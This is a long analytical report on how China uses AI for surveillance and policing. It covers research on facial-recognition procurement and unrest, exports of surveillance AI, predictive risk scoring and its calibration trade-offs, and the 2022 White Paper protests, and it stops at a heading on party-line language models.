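The authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020, but many detainees did not go home. Official figures show that courts sent more than half a million people to prison between 2017 and 2021, and Human Rights Watch says that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison.

The platform seems to have outlasted the camps. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, describes it as one of the systems that still collect and process data on the region's people. A second C4ADS study, summarised in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng 2026), used more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, some from 2025 and early 2026. The study's search terms included official categories such as "Persons Who Went Abroad and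 Did Not Return", which closely resembles one of the app's flags from 2017. However, the detailed evidence about rules and missions is nine years old, and the software behind them may have improved a great deal since then.

In Zhang's account of 2023, the process sounds much less automated. Local authorities in the Uyghur heartland received quotas for short-term detention. To meet them, officials searched the past ten years of residents' lives for reasons to detain them. Missing a weekly flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells was enough. Detainees spent up to 15 days in deliberately harsh conditions.

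Newer equipment automates more of the routine watching. In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi county ordered a surveillance system for about $113,000. Its 15 facial recognition devices control the canteen and the building entrances, and each can identify a face from a database of 50,000 in under a fifth of a second. When a student breaks curfew, the system sends out an alert with a photograph and the student's details, but a warden still has to go and find the student.

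## Chinese police purchases of facial recognition and their effect on AI innovation

Surveillance companies earn money from orders like the one from the school in Yanqi. Police orders may also give them a huge supply of video for training their software. If so, repression could make an authoritarian state better at AI. That would partly resolve Caplan's dilemma, in which a closed regime falls behind its neighbours.

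The main evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which argues that local unrest in China leads the police to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases dampen later unrest. It also argues that the companies that win the contracts go on to develop more software, for shops as well as for the police, and become more likely to export. The result could be an "AI-tocracy", in which AI helps keep the regime in power and the regime's spending helps AI advance.

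### Unrest and what the police bought afterwards

The figures on unrest come from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports worldwide. It recorded 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, which were protests, demands (for aid or a change of policy, for example) or threats (such as to boycott something). For purchases, the economists matched 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese government bodies issued between 2013 and 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition. This left 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. Only 1,095 of the companies, or 14%, had won such a contract. Some contracts were very large. In 2018 a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the province's population.

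The study compares prefectures, the administrative areas between a province and a county, from one quarter to the next. An average prefecture had 2.4 unrest events a quarter and signed 1.7 police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police purchases in the following quarter rose by 0.20 of a standard deviation (about 0.7 contracts). Most of the increase came in the quarter right after the unrest, and the effect then faded, so the police seem to have been reacting to events more than preparing for them. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

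A booming city might have both more unrest and a bigger police budget without one causing the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to find unrest that had nothing to do with budgets. They began with 18 daily measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, from 260 weather stations. They combined these with one another and with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather mostly matters when people are already inclined to protest. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps the useful predictors and discards the rest, to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. Finally, they measured how police purchases responded to the part of unrest that these combinations predicted.

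This method nearly doubled the estimate, from 0.20 to 0.38. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24, not far from the simple comparison. The direction of the effect looks much more secure than its size. The direction was the same when the economists used only rain, thunder and wind, and when they tried two other estimation methods. Weather by itself did not predict purchases, as it might have if storms simply made local governments spend more.

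### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy the most equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of prefectures could make facial recognition look as if it caused unrest. The study therefore tested whether, when the weather favoured unrest, less of it occurred in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, the basic estimate is roughly:

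unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × weather × AI

In a quarter when the weather predicts one standard deviation more unrest than usual, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture whose police had bought an average amount of facial recognition technology by the previous quarter. If the police had bought one standard deviation more, unrest rises by only 0.68, about 26% less. In average weather the extra technology makes almost no difference, so facial recognition seems to have reduced surges in unrest without lowering its everyday level.

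The basic estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, but becomes significant once the study allows for differences in population. Cameras without facial recognition had no detectable effect. A large stock of both cameras and facial recognition cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. However, prefectures with such stocks also had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because the police had equipped the most restive places first.

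Beraja and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that well-run prefectures might buy more technology of every kind and also have fewer grievances. If so, AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks should have had a similar effect, but it did not. Prefectures with more past unrest did not respond differently to the weather, nor did those whose leaders had a better chance of promotion. The result also held after accounting for police hiring. A police force that buys facial recognition after a protest may also detain the organisers or recruit informers among their friends, and the effects of these actions are harder to rule out because they do not appear in procurement records.

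The staffing figures are the most direct evidence on whether AI lets a regime depend on fewer people. Local police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The reduction in staffing needs was only partial. Someone still had to interpret the software's output, and an average prefecture was hiring about 59 police officers a year. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the authorities added both software and people.

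### What the contracts did for the companies

The second half of the claim concerns contracts that security agencies signed just after a quarter in which local unrest was above the median. The study infers from this timing that the contracts were politically motivated. It tracks each company before and after its first such contract.

Two years after the contract, a company had released about ten more software products than expected from its earlier output, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four for government, while the rest had no clear customer. The companies had not been speeding up their releases before they won the contracts. When the economists classified contracts by the unrest predicted from the weather instead of the unrest that occurred, the gain was about nine products.

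Any government contract might have had the same effect, so Beraja and colleagues compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a body such as a public bank or a school in a place with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers still released about ten more products. This comparison is less secure, however, because allowing for company size and contract value reduces the gap to about four products, with a margin of error that includes zero. The researchers reply that money is one way a contract helps a company, so adjusting for it hides part of the effect. That is fair, but it also means that ordinary revenue could explain much of the gain.

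The police suppliers were also between 3.2 and 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where few companies export. Companies that never won government contracts did not seem to suffer, even if they were in the same city or corporate group as one that had. If anything, some of them released more commercial software.

The study's measure of innovation has two limits. It counts new programs and major upgrades that companies registered with a ministry, such as a visual recognition system for shops, and by its own account these are generally small inventions. It also covers only facial recognition, so if police money drew engineers away from medical imaging or machine translation, the loss would not appear in the results. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier working paper, warned that surveillance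 states' demand for AI may promote growth but also distort innovation and crowd out other uses of resources.

### How police video ends up in commercial products

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman 2022), the published version of that paper, suggests why police work might help a company's other business. Good facial recognition requires many images of the same faces from different angles. Police cameras collect these all day, and few private companies can collect as many. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

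A company can use the same police video to develop products for both police and shops, whereas an engineer can't spend the same hour working on both. For example, the company can train a program to follow a suspect from one street camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. Even if the police forbid the company to keep the video, it may be able to keep the trained program.

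The paper expresses this in a simple model. A company's commercial output depends on government data, private data, inputs it can share between products (such as software for storing video), and the staff and equipment it assigns to commercial work. Its government output depends on the same data and shared inputs, but on separate staff and equipment. More government data raises commercial output directly, and the company may also learn to manage large datasets by working with it. But the police work may take staff away from commercial products, or the company may stop gathering its own data. The total effect in the model can be positive, zero or negative, so it has to be measured.

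The evidence comes from comparing data-rich police contracts with data-poor ones. A contract counts as data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person when the police awarded it.

Suppose that two similar companies each win a first contract to build a face-matching system for a city of a million people. The police in one city have 5,000 good cameras, and those in the other have 500. Both companies get paid, and both can tell future customers that they have worked for the police. But the first receives dozens of views of the same commuter in different light, while the second may receive only one or two. The study's average estimates suggest these increases in output after three years:

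| | Contract poor in data | Contract rich in data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government products | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Beraja and colleagues attribute the difference to data. The 1.9 extra commercial products equal about a fifth of the number these companies had released before their contracts. But about three quarters of the first company's commercial gain would have come with either contract. Some of that shared gain may also be due to data, since the second company gets video too, and some may be growth that would have happened anyway. Rich data gave companies an advantage, but it was probably not the main benefit of working for the police.

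Companies that won the data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. The gap remained when the economists controlled for these differences, the value of the contract and the wealth of the area. It also remained when they separately excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and companies working for governments in their home province, where political connections might have helped.

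### How far the findings reach

The contracts in these studies end in 2019 and the unrest data in 2020, but police have kept buying since then. In June 2026 the Hangzhou Municipal Public Security Bureau's *Public Tender Announcement for the Big Data Collaborative Security Platform Project* (2026) invited bids for a system for criminal investigators in one district. Zhao (2026) reported in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, published by the state-run Global Times, that Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across their camera network in November 2026. The effect on companies may no longer be as large, however. A company with little video in 2015 would have gained a great deal from its first police contract, while one that already has billions of images may gain much less.

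Buying a surveillance system also does not guarantee that it works. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 procurement notices issued between 2004 and May 2020, concluded that China's surveillance systems were at best partially coordinated and that their effectiveness was uncertain. *AI-tocracy* partly avoids this problem by measuring changes in unrest, but that measure also has weaknesses.

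Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and nearly half were threats, which often happen without a crowd. GDELT also depends on what journalists report, and the Chinese government controls the country's media. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest because such reports help Beijing monitor local officials. Their counts match those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, and the results are similar for all three kinds of event, even though some are more sensitive than others. But police with better surveillance may also be better at finding people who film protests or talk to reporters, in which case reported unrest would fall further than actual unrest.

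The counts are also very uneven. Their standard deviation is almost eight times their average, so a few cities with a lot of reported unrest could strongly influence the results.

Less unrest in individual prefectures may not make the country more stable. The method compares prefectures and removes the effect of anything that raises unrest nationwide, so it cannot show how facial recognition performs against a nationwide wave such as the protests of November 2022. Surveillance in one city may also move protests to another. Even if street protest ended completely, the regime would still be exposed to threats from its own elite.

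The idea of a self-reinforcing cycle has a more basic problem. If unrest makes the police buy AI and the AI reduces unrest, success should weaken the demand that pays for innovation, and the process would limit itself. The police evidently have other reasons to buy, because their purchases rose steadily after 2013, but then unrest is not what keeps the cycle going. The study also does not test whether the new software works better against unrest than the old, which a self-reinforcing cycle would require. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes most of its stability to AI, or most of its AI to repression, and they think other features of autocracy could cancel out the benefit.

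### What holds Chinese AI companies back

One such feature is the risk that the state will turn on a successful company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Over the next two years, the authorities fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan, removed the ride-hailing service Didi from app stores and wiped out most of the private tutoring industry.

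The campaign mainly hit consumer internet companies and largely spared police suppliers. This fits the argument behind *AI-tocracy*, which suggests that a ruler who needs a technology for political control has a reason to protect its makers' property. But the protection may be narrow, since companies whose products the security services did not need could not count on it. Several of those companies later became important developers of language models, and by February 2025, when Xi Jinping met Ma and other technology executives, the leadership had decided that it needed them as well.

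In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to Chinese police suppliers, including Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, because of their role in Xinjiang. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. Almost all the contracts in the two studies predate these measures, so the findings describe an industry that could still buy American chips and raise money from American investors.

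Companies that specialize in facial recognition have struggled financially. SenseTime lost money in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and by 2024 it earned most of its revenue from generative AI. Megvii withdrew its application for a Shanghai listing that year. Sanctions contributed to these problems, but so did fierce competition and slow payment by indebted local governments. Hikvision, which makes cameras as well as software, stayed profitable under the same sanctions. Years of police orders did not make the specialists financially secure. Sanctions may also have made surveillance companies more dependent on the Chinese state by driving away foreign customers and investors.

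Emigration and censorship probably matter less for facial recognition than for other kinds of AI. Many of China's best AI researchers have moved to the United States, although a growing number now stay. But face matching is a mature technology that no longer depends on a few exceptional people. It also produces no political speech to censor, whereas a chatbot's developer has to spend time and money keeping its answers within the Party's limits. Facial recognition may be close to the best case for the theory, because the police want it, they own the data it requires, and the regime's other controls barely hinder it.

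### Whether surveillance demand explains China's language models

China's position in AI now depends largely on language models, and most of their developers did not build their businesses on police contracts. Alibaba made its money in online shopping. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, started at a hedge fund, and the research firm Trivium China reported in April 2026 that it was seeking its first outside investment. Other developers started with venture capital.

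Police spending on surveillance contributed indirectly to language models by helping to train some of the engineers and managers who later moved into that field. SenseTime now develops language models, and one of its former vice-presidents founded MiniMax, another developer. But this link is much weaker than the one in the two studies, where particular contracts came before particular products.

The data-sharing mechanism also works poorly for language models, because developers train them mostly on text and computer code, which street video can't replace. Speech recognition is a partial exception. A representative of iFlytek, a leading speech company, called police reports an especially valuable input because "the data volume is extremely large", according to The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*.

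Police forces have started to use language models on a modest scale. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that most police applications of DeepSeek were still pilots, and that officers mainly used it for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Some forces were testing it for combining case files or analysing video. Local police work still relied heavily on human labour.

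Such use may bring DeepSeek neither money nor data. Its models are open-weight, so a police force or its contractor can run one without paying the company. The data bureau of Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, offers an example from outside the police. It installed R1 on a closed government network in February 2025, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025). The model runs without sending anything over the internet, so DeepSeek does not receive the bureau's records the way facial recognition companies once received street video.

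The money goes mainly to the companies that build systems around the model. In the armed forces, where procurement records give a clearer picture, Cheung and Lau found that private contractors had won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company from a coal-mining region whose machines run mostly on Huawei chips. Military demand may therefore help China's chip industry more than its model developers. This demand was also small, amounting to a few dozen notices in six months on a platform that publishes about 25,000 a day.

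Beijing also does not seem to be using government demand to favour one developer. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover language models in government offices, recommend no particular model or supplier. The Chinese state supports AI in many other ways, including subsidies and investment funds, but this support does not depend on demand for surveillance.

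With language models, the benefit mostly flows in the opposite direction from the one described in *AI-tocracy*. Companies built the models for commercial reasons, and the security services are now finding uses for them. This could change as language models merge with computer vision. Hikvision and Huawei already sell surveillance products that combine the two, which let officers search footage by typing a description. The police have the large amounts of video that developers need to train such systems.

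### Sales to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance technology from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215.

China and the United States differed more in their customers. The study divides the world's 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a group of autocracies and weak democracies. The average country in the less democratic group made 2.2 facial recognition deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 and 2.4. China's exports of other advanced technologies did not go disproportionately to less democratic countries, and Chinese aid did not explain the pattern in facial recognition.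 American companies may be less willing to announce sales to dictators, but China's deals were also more concentrated in less democratic countries than those of exporters other than the United States.

Unrest seems to prompt governments outside China to buy surveillance AI, as it does within China. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher than usual, the chance that the country would buy Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, though the lower estimate is not quite statistically significant. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and purchases from the United States did not rise with unrest. Imports of Chinese weapons did rise with unrest, so some of these governments were probably strengthening their control by several means at once.

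Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest saw the quality of their elections decline, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused this. A government that intends to rig an election may also want better surveillance, so it is difficult to tell what effect the AI had.

One of the 21 heavier buyers during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. This is the most direct evidence that the exports entrench regimes, but it is weak, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five if both groups were equally likely to democratise.

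The trade has continued since the period covered by the data. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a police technology fair in Jiangsu province where the exhibits included a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife, and reports exports to more than 20 countries. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest also saw their elections deteriorate, by about as much as buyers of Chinese AI did, though the estimate is less certain. Of the 23 American companies in the study, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had published policies against such sales.

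## China's nationwide police AI and the protests of November 2022

Police across China now use AI for much more than facial recognition. The Chinese term for building AI into policing, internal security and military work is intelligentization. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe it as a workaround, because Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms are supposed to give the central leadership a better view of that bureaucracy without restructuring it. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this effort, meant to eliminate old vulnerabilities, may create new ones.

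### Merged databases, risk scores and robots

*Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) described AI policing as the latest stage of a project to connect surveillance equipment nationwide with the personal information in public records. In 2017, the retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, on using AI to predict threats to social order.

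Many cities now have a "city brain", a platform that combines data from different departments. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls and waste disposal violations, and by 2021 it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. The district's platform sits above township platforms, which sit above neighbourhood ones. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang commissioned software for its own platform, which Baidu eventually supplied. The software had to spot illegally parked vehicles. It also had to monitor crowds and trigger alarms that officials could pass up to the district, but the town did not specify what sort of crowd would merit an alarm.

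These systems seem to work best when the police already know who they are looking for. In 2020 Hangzhou's system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 model to its city brain in February 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar plans that year. Ryan and colleagues think police use of generative AI is still at an early stage. They caution that officials and suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

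Predicting trouble is harder, but China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a series of patents for doing it. In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy proposed a system that uses cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect an unusual gathering before it becomes a "mass incident", the official euphemism for protests, strikes and riots. If the system misses one, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection.

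A patent from a law university in Chongqing describes a system for assessing petitioners, people who ask the authorities to put right a wrong. Sensors would monitor them for signs of heightened emotion when they met officials. The software would also class petitioners as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year, or had stayed indoors for a week. These criteria resemble some used in Xinjiang and would flag many people who are merely poor, ill or angry. But a patent is only a proposal, and China Media Project considers it an open question whether the police will fully deploy all these systems.

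Several of the proposals also depend on grid workers, usually paid neighbourhood staff who monitor an assigned area and report what they see through an app. The AI would sort their reports, but a person would still have to notice changes such as a neighbour no longer going out.

Robots have taken over a few police tasks. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, the police have developed more than 20 robot dogs and also traffic robots that tell riders to wear helmets. Ji (2026) reports in *AI-empowered safety*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, that the robots will patrol residential areas on their own and send alerts to a command centre. Officers can view the robots' camera feeds through augmented reality glasses. According to an essay on the website of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), police in Chinese cities increasingly work from command centres, and AI surveillance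 can reduce the Party's reliance on human officers. The Wuxi robots spare officers walking and some risk, but officers still handle any confrontation.

Some products deserve more suspicion. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) covers a police equipment exhibition in Beijing where companies said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera can plausibly estimate someone's pulse, but police can't determine a motive from that.

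### Prosecutors and courts

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, while stressing that AI would only assist judges. Shanghai had already launched its "206 System", developed by the speech-recognition company iFlytek, in 2019. The system combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether evidence is complete and estimates how dangerous a suspect is, to help officials decide on arrest or a suspended sentence. Two academics with inside access found that decisions about detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendation but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy.

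AI probably has little effect on verdicts. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and the Party already controls the police, prosecutors and judges. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI worsens existing threats to defendants but does not create new kinds of threat. The main gain so far may be speed. Anhui province says its system, which handles cases such as theft and dangerous driving, cut prosecutors' review time by 50% to 70%.

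Shanghai's newer software also monitors prosecutors' decisions. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the software recommends prosecution, or wants probation when it recommends prison, must explain the decision and send a form to a superior for approval. Prosecutors can still be lenient, but doing so now takes more work and leaves a record. In 2024, Shenzhen introduced a system for judges that prompts them to address doubtful points and drafts judgments based on their decisions. It began with civil and commercial suits, but the court wants to extend it to every kind of case.

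### Tools that monitor officials

The Party's anti-corruption investigators use AI on officials more directly. *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an October 2026 article by Lü Jingsheng that lists some results. In Laixi, Shandong province, a village financial administrator had mixed stolen land compensation with private business money, and investigators used a data platform to untangle the accounts in 40 days. In Xuyong county, Sichuan province, software went through nearly ten years of public contract records. Investigators then identified 35 suspicious winning bids, opened cases against seven people and detained one.

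Lü wrote for a nationalist, Maoist-leaning research platform and was arguing for more such technology, so these are presumably the best examples available. Even so, one of them suggests a high rate of false alarms. In Jingmen, Hubei province, 43 data models flagged more than 3,900 entries as suspicious, which produced 85 leads, or about one for every 46 entries. A lead is only a reason to investigate, so some of the 85 may have been false alarms too.

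These tools matter for entrenchment because insiders have usually been the greatest danger to a dictator. Tracing money could expose officials who buy support as well as those who take bribes, and corruption charges are a convenient way to remove a rival. But the people in Lü's examples are village administrators, a nursing home's deputy director and a former deputy bureau director, none of whom could have organised a coup. Cowhig adds that such systems can favour centralisation, but their effect in practice depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. A security chief who controlled these systems could become more dangerous to the leader.

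### The official case for police AI

Criminal cases in China fell by 12.8% in 2025, and Ji calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. Ji's article also describes models that look for signs of fraud, such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts, and send warnings to local police, who can contact a likely victim before any money is sent. The earthquake warning service reaches more than 400 million users. When a 5.5-magnitude earthquake struck Yibin, in Sichuan, in June 2026, more than two million mobile phone users received warnings.

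These benefits may be real, and they help explain why many people in China tolerate or even welcome the technology. But the crime figure is weak evidence that AI reduced crime, because crime can fall for other reasons and Ji does not compare places that had the technology with similar places that lacked it. The figure also depends partly on which cases the police choose to record, and their superiors reward them for low numbers.

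Success against fraud would also be weak evidence that the police can predict dissent. Fraud is common and its victims usually report it, so a developer can compare the model's warnings with what happened. People planning a protest are rare and try to hide, and if the police detain them first, nobody learns whether they would have protested.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this kind of prediction forces every autocrat to make an unpleasant choice, which they call the calibration dilemma. The system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. "There's no perfect setting," Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*. If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also harass more harmless people, who may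 become opponents as a result. Raising it leaves more people in peace, but the police then miss more real opponents.

Suppose a police AI monitors a city of 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. At a loose setting, it catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At a strict setting, it catches 50% of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

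| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Organisers as a share of all those flagged | 0.9% | 4.8% |

More than 99% of the people the loose setting flags are harmless, even though the setting sounds accurate, because the city has 9,999 harmless residents for every organiser. If a pair of officers could check four people a day, clearing the list would take about 50,000 officer-days. The strict setting flags 90,000 fewer people and reduces the work to about 5,000 officer-days, but it misses 400 more organisers, and about 95% of the people it flags are still harmless.

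How hard it is to choose a threshold for flagging people depends on what the police then do to them and how much the regime cares about its mistakes. Wrongly sending someone to a camp for a year ruins their life and angers their family, which is far worse than annoying them with a phone call. In Xinjiang the authorities accepted enormous numbers of false positives because they were willing to detain a large part of a minority that had little power to resist. Treating residents of Shanghai that way would be much riskier. A government can also use different thresholds for different groups, and lower them before a Party congress or an anniversary.

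Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between the two errors. Local officials tighten control to meet stability targets, the public reacts, and the central government suddenly loosens the rules and tries to repair the damage. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy.

### The White Paper protests

For nearly three years China tried to stop every outbreak of covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and losing a green code could bar someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal.

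In 2022 officials in Henan province also used the health codes for political purposes. Customers of several rural banks had lost access to their savings and planned to travel there to protest, but many found their codes had turned red. Zhengzhou's discipline authorities later said officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, and punished five of the people responsible.

That October, banners calling Xi a dictator appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown measures had kept the victims from escaping. Within days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words that a censor could search for. Most protesters wanted an end to lockdowns, but some in Shanghai called for Xi and the Communist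 Party to step down.

The protests took place despite hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras, strict online censorship and an app that could restrict people's movements. They spread too quickly for the police to prevent, and there were few organisers to find. Many participants were ordinary people who had seen the same news and shared the same frustration, so even a perfect system for identifying organisers would have had little basis for flagging them a month earlier.

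Surveillance worked much better after the protests. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Phones may have helped as much as cameras, since a mask does not hide a phone's location. The authorities also punished some participants and censored references to the protests. Protesters who were visited now know that a mask and a large crowd will not keep them anonymous, which may make them less willing to join the next protest.

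On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the covid rules, and it soon abandoned its zero-covid policy. The protests probably hastened this, but they were not the only cause. The government had already eased some rules on 11 November, the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could contain it, and the lockdowns were hurting the economy and draining local budgets. No one can say how much longer zero-covid would have lasted without the protests.

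The episode supports the idea of whiplash better than it supports the calibration dilemma. People were mainly angry about lockdowns, which covered whole districts regardless of how an algorithm rated individual residents. The red codes in Henan were deliberate abuse, so a more accurate system would not have prevented them. Red codes assigned by mistake fit the dilemma better, but they were only one grievance among many.

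The protests were also a limited test of whether surveillance can keep a regime in power. They forced or hastened a change of policy, but there was no public sign that the army or senior officials were wavering, and giving way on covid was a much smaller concession for the Party than giving up power. Iran's rulers faced a harder test in January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces despite AI cameras that the state had installed to catch women without headscarves. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that extreme violence saved the regime, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

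Protest in China has continued since 2022. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, which records public dissent and shows incidents still rising as digital control has deepened. They argue that censorship does not remove the unpaid wages, demolished homes and pollution that people protest about, and that heavy surveillance may reduce trust in the government. They also accept that surveillance may be preventing some protests, and a rising count can't show how many would have happened without it. The rise is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduced local surges of unrest, because grievances may have grown faster than the police's ability to contain them. Better recording could also account for some of the rise.

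### Would better AI remove the dilemma?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". Their first of three reasons is that real threats are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly flag harmless people. They add that no amount of processing power can change this.

That is true for a given error rate, but better AI could lower the rate. If the system in the imaginary city still flagged 900 organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other people, the police would have a list of about 1,900 names, nearly half of them organisers. They could check everyone on it in a few weeks.

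A second round of checks could achieve much the same. Suppose a language model read the messages, travel records and police files of everyone flagged at the loose setting, kept 90% of the organisers on the list and cleared 99% of the others. That would leave 810 organisers and about 1,000 harmless people. This assumes that the two systems make different mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same records. Reading 100,000 files once took an organisation like the Stasi, but software can now do it cheaply. The regime would still have to trade missed organisers against harmless people flagged, but it might readily accept that.

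More data about individuals can improve predictions only up to a point, because some people have not yet decided what they will do. Many who held up blank paper in November 2022 probably decided to protest only that week. More data about their past might have shown that they were unhappy, but so were millions of others who stayed at home. For spontaneous protests, the police may do better with systems like the one from the Fujian academy, which look for crowds instead of suspicious individuals. A false alarm about a crowd only wastes a patrol's trip, so the police can set the threshold very low. That could help them break up a protest in its first hour, if protests do not begin in too many places at once.

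The second reason is that people adapt. Once they know what the system looks for, they use coded language, leave their phones at home or talk in person. These tactics can backfire. People in China need their identity cards for many purchases, including SIM cards and even tickets to stand-up comedy, The New York Times reports, so anyone who tries to leave no trace may stand out. Avoiding phones also makes it harder to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian still expect the public to learn, and think that much of the technology's power is a bluff that works because people believe the state sees everything. They argue that each visible failure weakens that belief.

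The third reason, and the hardest for engineers to fix, is that the people who supply the data have incentives to distort it. Local officials have a reason to hide unrest when they must demonstrate stability, and to exaggerate threats when Beijing asks for vigilance. Vendors also overstate how reliable their products are. A model trained on such records will learn what officials found useful to report, and its precise-looking scores may make leaders more confident in bad information.

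AI gives the central government a partial answer by letting it monitor the officials too. A camera feed that goes straight to a higher office is harder to falsify than a written report, and a model can detect when a county's reports of calm do not match its hospital admissions or phone traffic. Rinaldi and Mei describe this kind of central visibility. But it works best where there are two independent records of the same thing, as when investigators in Laixi compared compensation payments with bank accounts. Discontent leaves no such records, and people who fear surveillance pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Their pretence then appears in the data as support for the government. Better AI may therefore help a regime find organisers and dishonest officials well before it helps the leadership learn how many people would join a protest once it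 had begun.

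## Chinese language models trained to follow the party line

Chatbots may influence people's private beliefs, which the police cannot easily discover. By official count, more than 500 million people in China were using generative AI by the middle of 2025. The law requires the companies that serve them to keep their models' answers within the Party's political line, so China is already trying out ideologically constrained models on a huge scale. If they work as intended, fewer reformers like Gorbachev may emerge from within the Party.

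### What the rules require

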